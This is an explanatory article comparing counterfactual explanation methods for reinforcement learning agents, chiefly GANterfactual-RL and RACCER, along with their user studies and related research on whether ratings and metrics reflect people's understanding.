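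### Translating one action's images into another's

GANterfactual-RL, from Huber and colleagues, doesn't need access to the agent's internals. It sorts recorded images by the action the agent chose in each, then trains an image generator to translate images from one group to another. Similar programs turn horses in photographs into zebras while leaving the background unchanged.

The training has three goals. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic scenes. The discriminator also learns to guess which action the agent would choose, and the generator has to produce images for which the guess is the requested action. The third goal is to change nothing else. For this, the generator translates each image to the new action's group and back again, and the training penalises any difference from the original:

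$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s, a^\diamond), a)\rVert_1$$

If the generator changed the colour of the kitchen wall when altering the state, it would have to restore the exact colour when converting the state back, so it is easier to leave the wall unchanged.

The method uses the discriminator's prediction in place of the policy's action, so the generator can produce an image that the discriminator classifies as the target action but in which the real agent does something else. Huber and colleagues ran the actual policy only to evaluate the finished method.

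Sorting images by action helps in the household that usually keeps its milk on the bottom shelf. An exact reverse model would mostly show the owner milk on that shelf. If we instead group images by the robot's most likely action, the "pick up the milk" group contains only images with milk on the top shelf, so the translated picture should show it there. However, the method ignores what happens after the action, so the picture shows where the robot would reach for a carton even if the robot usually drops it.

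The generator also needs many examples of every action. For each Pacman agent, the researchers sampled 400,000 states, removed duplicates and discarded some examples of the common actions so that no action dominated. This left about 41,000 to 277,000 images per agent. When they skipped their cleaning steps for one agent, the share of pictures that passed the policy check fell from 59% to 45%. If the coffee robot has six actions and picks up milk once in 200 steps, a sample of 400,000 steps would contain 2,000 pick-ups. Cutting every other action to 2,000 examples would leave only 12,000 images.

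### People understood more and liked it less

Huber and colleagues tested their counterfactual images with 90 people from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, 30 in each of three groups, and analysed the answers of 81. Everyone saw five important moments from each of three Pacman agents, along with the action the agent took. One group saw only this, while the other two could also move a slider to turn each image into a counterfactual, made with GANterfactual-RL for one group and with the method from Olson and colleagues for the other.

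The agents had different rewards. One earned most by eating blue ghosts, one earned points only for power pills, and one was rewarded for every step it survived. Participants chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent. They got one point per agent if they picked the right object and no wrong one, and picking Pacman did not count as wrong.

| Explanation | People analysed | Mean score out of 3 |
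|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Method of Olson and colleagues | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038). The researchers expected the older method's pictures to mislead people and tested only for that, so they did not establish that the rise from 0.80 to 1.18 was a real improvement.

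The groups became unequal because the researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or were far too quick. Nobody in the group without counterfactuals could be excluded for not looking at them, so the exclusions may have removed careless people mainly from the other two groups. This can't account for the main result, because the GANterfactual-RL group would still average 1.27 if all seven people excluded from it had scored zero. Its lead over the older method is less secure, because that method's group would average 1.10 if its two excluded people had also scored zero.

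In a second task, participants chose which of two agents should play for them, first to score more points and then to survive longer. The explanations made no significant difference. People may have understood an agent's strategy without knowing how well it works in Pacman. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average, about nine times as long as the others, but it scored 944 points, while the agent that hunted blue ghosts scored 2,036. Someone who correctly saw that an agent was avoiding ghosts could still wrongly expect it to score more points.

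Participants also rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. After the first task, the group without counterfactuals averaged 3.77 and the group with the older pictures 3.20, a significant difference (p = 0.004). Huber and colleagues report that people with GANterfactual-RL were not more satisfied than people without counterfactuals (p = 0.996). This understates the result, because the test was one-sided and a p-value that close to 1 strongly suggests lower satisfaction. Testing for lower satisfaction would have given a p-value of about 0.004.

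The group that learned the most was therefore probably less satisfied than the group that learned the least. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures, and interpreting counterfactuals takes effort. People who saw no counterfactuals didn't have to make that effort, and they could not know what they were missing. The doctoral thesis *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) still lists low satisfaction among the problems for future work.

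### Searching for a state the agent can reach

A redrawn image may show a situation that the agent could never get into. RACCER, from Gajcin and Dusparic, avoids this by starting in the real state and trying out sequences of the agent's actions in a simulator. It builds a tree of the states they lead to, explores the promising branches further, and runs the policy in every state it has found. Only states in which the policy chooses the counterfactual action remain as candidates. RACCER then picks the one with the lowest total of three penalties:

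$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

*Reachability*, R, is the number of actions needed to get to the state, scaled between 0 and 1. *Fidelity*, F, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions by itself. The last penalty, S, accounts for chance events. RACCER repeats the actions several times (ten in the experiments), and S is the fraction of repeats that end in a state where the policy doesn't choose the counterfactual action. The weights α, β and γ set how much each penalty counts.

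For example, suppose the coffee robot turns towards the table with probability 0.05 and makes each of the next two moves with probability 0.8. The probability of the whole route is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, so F is 0.968, close to the worst possible value.

To search from the empty fridge, RACCER would need a simulated copy of the kitchen with the milk on the table. The robot would have to go to the table to reach the carton, and a policy that has never found milk there might not choose "pick up the milk" even with the carton in front of it. The search would then find nothing. If the policy did choose it, the owner would see the robot at the table and the route it took. Neither result would suggest putting the milk back in the fridge, because the owner is the one who moves groceries. The search could find that answer only if the simulator included a person who restocks the fridge.

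RACCER also finds future states, whereas a reverse model generates the state before the action. Gajcin and Dusparic compare "had your income been higher, you would have been approved" with "if you increase your income, you will be approved". RACCER gives the second kind of answer, called a *prefactual*. This helps someone who wants to know what to do next, provided that the agent can do it.

| Method | What it needs | Does it run the policy? | Likely answer at the empty fridge |
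|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse world model | the agent's recordings and usually a forward model | no | a fridge with milk, or the empty fridge again |
| Olson and colleagues | recordings and the inside of the policy network | on the altered code, not on the picture | the same fridge with a carton drawn in |
| GANterfactual-RL | many recorded images sorted by the agent's choice | only in a later evaluation | the same fridge with a carton drawn in |
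| RACCER | a simulator, the policy and its action values | on every candidate | the robot at the table, or nothing |

### RACCER against GANterfactual-RL

Gajcin and Dusparic compared the two methods in a game on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent needs a clear line of fire, but trees and walls stand in the way. It can walk round them or chop them down, and they sometimes reappear.

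All of RACCER's states obeyed the rules of the game and passed the policy check, because RACCER visits only states that the simulator allows and discards those that fail the check. Of GANterfactual-RL's states, 76% obeyed the rules and 58% passed the check. GANterfactual-RL was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for images. It struggled more with a poorly trained agent, for which only 47% of its states obeyed the rules. States are difficult to sort by action when the agent often acts inconsistently.

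For the user study, the researchers recruited 153 people through Prolific. After attention checks, 63 remained in the RACCER group and 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group. Participants learned about two agents, one that took low-penalty routes around the walls and one that chopped through them to finish quickly. For each agent, they studied ten situations with counterfactuals for "chop" and "shoot", then predicted its action in ten new situations without explanations.

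| Measure | RACCER | GANterfactual-RL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 76.19% | 70.94% | 0.0185 |
| Chose the right agent for a goal | 53.17% | 58.62% | 0.6509 |

The difference in predictions is about one more correct answer in 20. The second measure resembles the choice between Pacman agents. Participants had to say which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. With only two agents to choose from, neither group did much better than guessing.

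People rated RACCER's explanations as more useful (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.0190), but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. The result for actionability (p = 0.0729) is disappointing, since RACCER's main purpose is to find states that are easy to reach. After a Bonferroni correction for the questionnaire's seven ratings, only the difference in usefulness remains significant.

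Every participant saw some kind of counterfactual, so the study can't show that either method is better than showing none. People might predict many of the moves from the rules alone. The researchers also showed only counterfactuals that obeyed the rules. This was necessary for the test, but it meant that GANterfactual-RL's group never saw the impossible scenes the method often produces, so the gap between the methods could be larger in practice.

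### Moving bikes between stations

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* applies these methods outside games, to a simulated bike-sharing scheme modelled on New York's. The agent transfers up to ten bikes at a time between five stations so that none runs out. Each state consists of 38 numbers describing things such as the bikes at each station and the weather. The researchers asked for explanations of 100 decisions. They didn't specify which other action the agent should take, so they accepted any state in which it would have acted differently.

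GANterfactual-RL, adapted to work with numbers, was compared with the original RACCER and two faster versions of it. RACCER-Advance looks for a different future state, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for other actions that would have led the agent to a different current state.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
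| GANterfactual-RL | at least 14 hours | under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | none | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

The best method for a system depends partly on how soon people need an answer. Three minutes is acceptable for an engineer investigating one strange decision but too long for an operator who has to approve a transfer. RACCER needs no preparation for a new policy, but the researchers had to modify the simulator to restart from any state.

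Even the original RACCER changed 31% of the features on average, or about 12 of the 38 numbers. GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. An operator would struggle to tell which changes mattered, and the researchers didn't test the explanations on people. The scheme also has far fewer stations than a real city would, and the search would take longer with more stations and possible transfers.

RACCER-Rewind comes closest to a reverse world model because it also changes the past, but it changes only the agent's actions and leaves everything else to the simulator. This makes sense for bikes, since a shortage at one station often results from earlier transfers. For the coffee robot, RACCER-Rewind could go back to when the robot took the cup and send the robot along another route, but the milk would still be on the table. A reverse model can generate a kitchen in which somebody else left the milk somewhere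 else.

### What good ratings are worth

The Pacman study suggests that people can learn from explanations they don't like. With ordinary predictors, people often like explanations without clearly learning more from them. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, summarise earlier studies in which people consistently rated counterfactual explanations as useful or satisfying, but tests of their understanding gave mixed results. Their own study and another from 2026 help to show what such ratings can and can't replace. Neither study involved agents, and participants saw tables of facts about houses, mushrooms or patients, with no actions or sequence of events.

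Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a predictor. Each person saw either no explanation, a score for how much each feature mattered, a single-point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. A single-point counterfactual gives one exact set of changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000, and an interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature. For the coffee robot, a single point would be a picture of the carton in one exact spot, while an interval would be "anywhere on the top shelf".

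In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the prediction and its explanation before estimating the true price. Only participants shown intervals were significantly more accurate than those shown no explanation (p < 0.05). For participants shown single points, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so these results do not support the claim that intervals are superior to single points.

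The next 20 rounds were more like the tests with agents. Participants saw only the house and had to estimate both its price and the price the predictor would give. None of the explanations made a significant difference to either estimate. People given intervals had apparently made better use of the predictions they were shown without learning to anticipate new ones.

In the last 30 rounds, participants chose whether to rely on the predictor or on themselves. With complete information about the house, people with intervals chose the predictor more often than people without explanations (p < 0.01). When the researchers hid three of the ten features, this difference disappeared. Röber and colleagues treat reliance as a sign of trust, and measuring it is more informative than asking people how much they trust a system. Relying on the predictor was usually sensible because people made larger errors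 by themselves. But the study used only one predictor, so we can't tell whether people with intervals would have relied less on a bad one.

Researchers often compare counterfactual methods by automatic measures, such as how many features change, instead of running user studies. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these measures with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The counterfactuals concerned whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease.

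Across all 85, only one measure was significantly related to the combined rating (r = 0.307). It compares how close the altered case is to real examples of the predicted class with how close it is to real examples of the other classes. The number of changed features was almost unrelated to the ratings overall. It was related to them in one direction for mushrooms, several measures were related to them in the opposite direction for obesity, and no measure was significantly related to them for heart disease.

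The direction of these relationships is uncertain. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer changes in the mushroom explanations, because more changes were associated with lower ratings. But their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower rating meant a better opinion. Unless they reversed the scores before the analysis, which the paper doesn't mention, people preferred more changes. The overall relationship is weak either way.

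Combining the measures did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and on average each kind predicted new ratings worse than guessing the mean. With only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so it can't rule out a modest one. Still, the results give little reason to use these measures in place of people's opinions.

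Ratings are the wrong target for someone who wants people to understand an agent. In the Pacman study, a measure that predicted satisfaction perfectly could have ranked giving no explanation above using GANterfactual-RL. The results also don't weaken the case for a policy check. Liedeker and colleagues used only counterfactuals that changed the predictor's output, so their participants never had to judge a false explanation.
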